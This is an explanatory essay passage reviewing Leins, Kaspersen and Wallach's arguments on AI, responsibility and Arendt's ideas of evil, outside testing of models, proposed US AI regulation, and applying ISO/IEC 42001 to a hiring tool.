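Leins also draws on two early critics of computing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that computers cannot know things by intuition as people do. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first chatbot, thought that AI should not replace people in positions that call for respect and care. Weizenbaum's argument has held up better. Computers now do much that once seemed to need human intuition, but a judge could still owe a defendant a human hearing even if a program predicted sentences perfectly. Leins agrees with Weizenbaum that some tasks are not for computers, though she doesn't offer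 a test for deciding which ones, and she says her family's history in Nazi Germany shapes her view.

### Arendt and the "evil" essay

In Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023), Leins, Anja Kaspersen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach make the much broader accusation that generative AI encourages people to obey without question, because it states falsehoods with great confidence to people who half believe in its magic. They took their terms from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. Arendt was struck by how ordinary Eichmann seemed, and used "the banality of evil" for the harm that such people do by following instructions without question.

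They also say a company that leaves a decision to an unreliable system can deny blame for it, much as some companies hire consultants to justify what they wanted to do anyway. They call this "moral outsourcing", a term from the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, who observed that nobody talks about "my racist toaster". The paper with Lau and Baldwin had already cited a 1996 version of this worry from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued that so many people build a computer system that it is hard to say who is responsible, and that users readily blame the machine.

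Leaded petrol is their example of how a harmful product spreads even when people know the danger. Lead stopped engines from knocking. Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol, had suffered from lead poisoning. Less harmful solutions were possible, but companies developed them only after legislators changed the incentives.

Arendt's other idea is "radical evil", which treats human beings, or some of them, as superfluous. Leins, Kaspersen and Wallach say that much AI development aims to make human effort redundant and reduces people to data points. Well-meaning employees who are just doing their jobs may therefore help bring about something radically evil. They add that AI developers are not like Eichmann and AI systems are not like gas chambers. They conclude that generative AI should have no power until it has substantial safeguards that independent reviewers can examine and that restrain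 governments as well as companies. They would prohibit any tool that enables totalitarianism.

The argument is weakest where it moves from redundant effort to superfluous people. A washing machine makes effort redundant without implying that anyone is worthless. Leins, Kaspersen and Wallach partly concede this when they write that eliminating jobs is "arguably evil" if nobody works out how people will then get the resources to live. The harm then depends less on the technology than on wages, taxes and welfare, which governments can change. The argument about responsibility is stronger without Arendt's concept of radical evil.

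Leins, Kaspersen and Wallach also repeat a complaint from their earlier articles, that talk of future existential risk distracts from present harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this idea in 2025 in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Contrary to the complaint, participants who read dramatic warnings remained just as worried about current problems. The experiments measured only what individuals worry about, so such talk could still distract legislators or research funders. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) are more careful in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, where they criticise the extreme positions in the debate but say that they take long-term risks seriously too. Leins, Kaspersen and Wallach are also less dismissive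 than their complaint suggests, because they share a fear with many people who warn of existential risk, that AI may soon exceed "any prospect of understanding and controlling those systems".

Their statement that "we currently lack the tools to test" generative models was too strong even in June 2023. OpenAI had already let an outside group, now called METR, test GPT-4 before its release that March. Outside testing has since grown a lot. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its employees', and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The companies still control part of what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but in a November assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI research was speeding up, it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

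Independent review alone would not have stopped leaded petrol, since its inventor already knew that lead was poisonous. Somebody also needs the power to act when a review finds a danger. The news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is close to what Leins, Kaspersen and Wallach asked for. None of the proposals is law, and a regulator inside the government would be poorly placed to restrain the government itself.

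### A hiring tool under ISO/IEC 42001

Most organisations never build an advanced model but do buy software that uses AI, and Leins's work for Standards Australia deals with these organisations. In November 2024 she presented ISO/IEC 42001 to businesses in Sydney, at an event announced in Standards Australia's *Applying the AI Management System Standard for Practical Success* (2024). The standard, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should govern its AI. Cybernion's *What Is ISO 42001?* (2026), a vendor's guide, explains that the standard requires a management system, not a one-off test of a model. Organisations can seek certification on a three-year cycle, but Australian law doesn't require it.

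The method is a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. Suppose a company wants software that ranks job applicants. In the planning stage, managers decide who is responsible for the tool and assess what it could do to applicants. If the supplier trained it on the company's past hiring, it might mark down people who took time off to raise children. The consultancy KPMG also lists oversight of suppliers among the requirements, so the managers should ask how the supplier tested the software. The company might then try the software while a recruiter reads every application it ranks low. After some months, staff check whether it has favoured any group and whether recruiters overrule it. They correct, restrict or withdraw the tool, and the cycle starts again.

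According to its announcement, the Sydney event would explain why "compliance and rules-based approaches are no longer fit for purpose". This seems odd given that Leins, a lawyer, wants armies to comply with existing rules. The phrase probably means that checking a system once is not enough if the system changes, which also applies to weapons that learn.

A company could decide against the hiring tool during planning, for example because it receives few enough applications for a recruiter to read them all. But the standard lets the company decide how much risk to accept, so managers who want the tool can record the danger and buy it anyway. An Article 36 reviewer, by contrast, must assess a weapon against law that the army did not write. The nearest equivalent for a hiring tool is discrimination law, which the company must obey with or without a certificate.

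Companies that sell AI also have an interest in the standards. Standards Australia (2025) reported that the international committee had published 39 AI standards and was developing 45 more. It also listed Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among the sponsors of the committee's October 2025 meeting. Sponsorship doesn't show that either company influenced the text of any standard, but Leins, Kaspersen and Wallach had compared letting the industry lead on policy to letting a fox guard a henhouse, and the same concern applies here.

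O'Brien and Vallee, in *Global AI regulation is spreading quickly. How can leaders get ready?*, recommend that Australian government agencies adopt the standard early, partly because it can help them when they buy AI. They add that agencies need their own experts because the agencies will decide whether they can use a system responsibly. Leins's advice to organisations includes working out who owns complex systems and data. For the hiring tool, establishing ownership could matter more than the certificate, because a manager named as responsible for the software has a good reason to refuse it and will find it harder to blame the software later.
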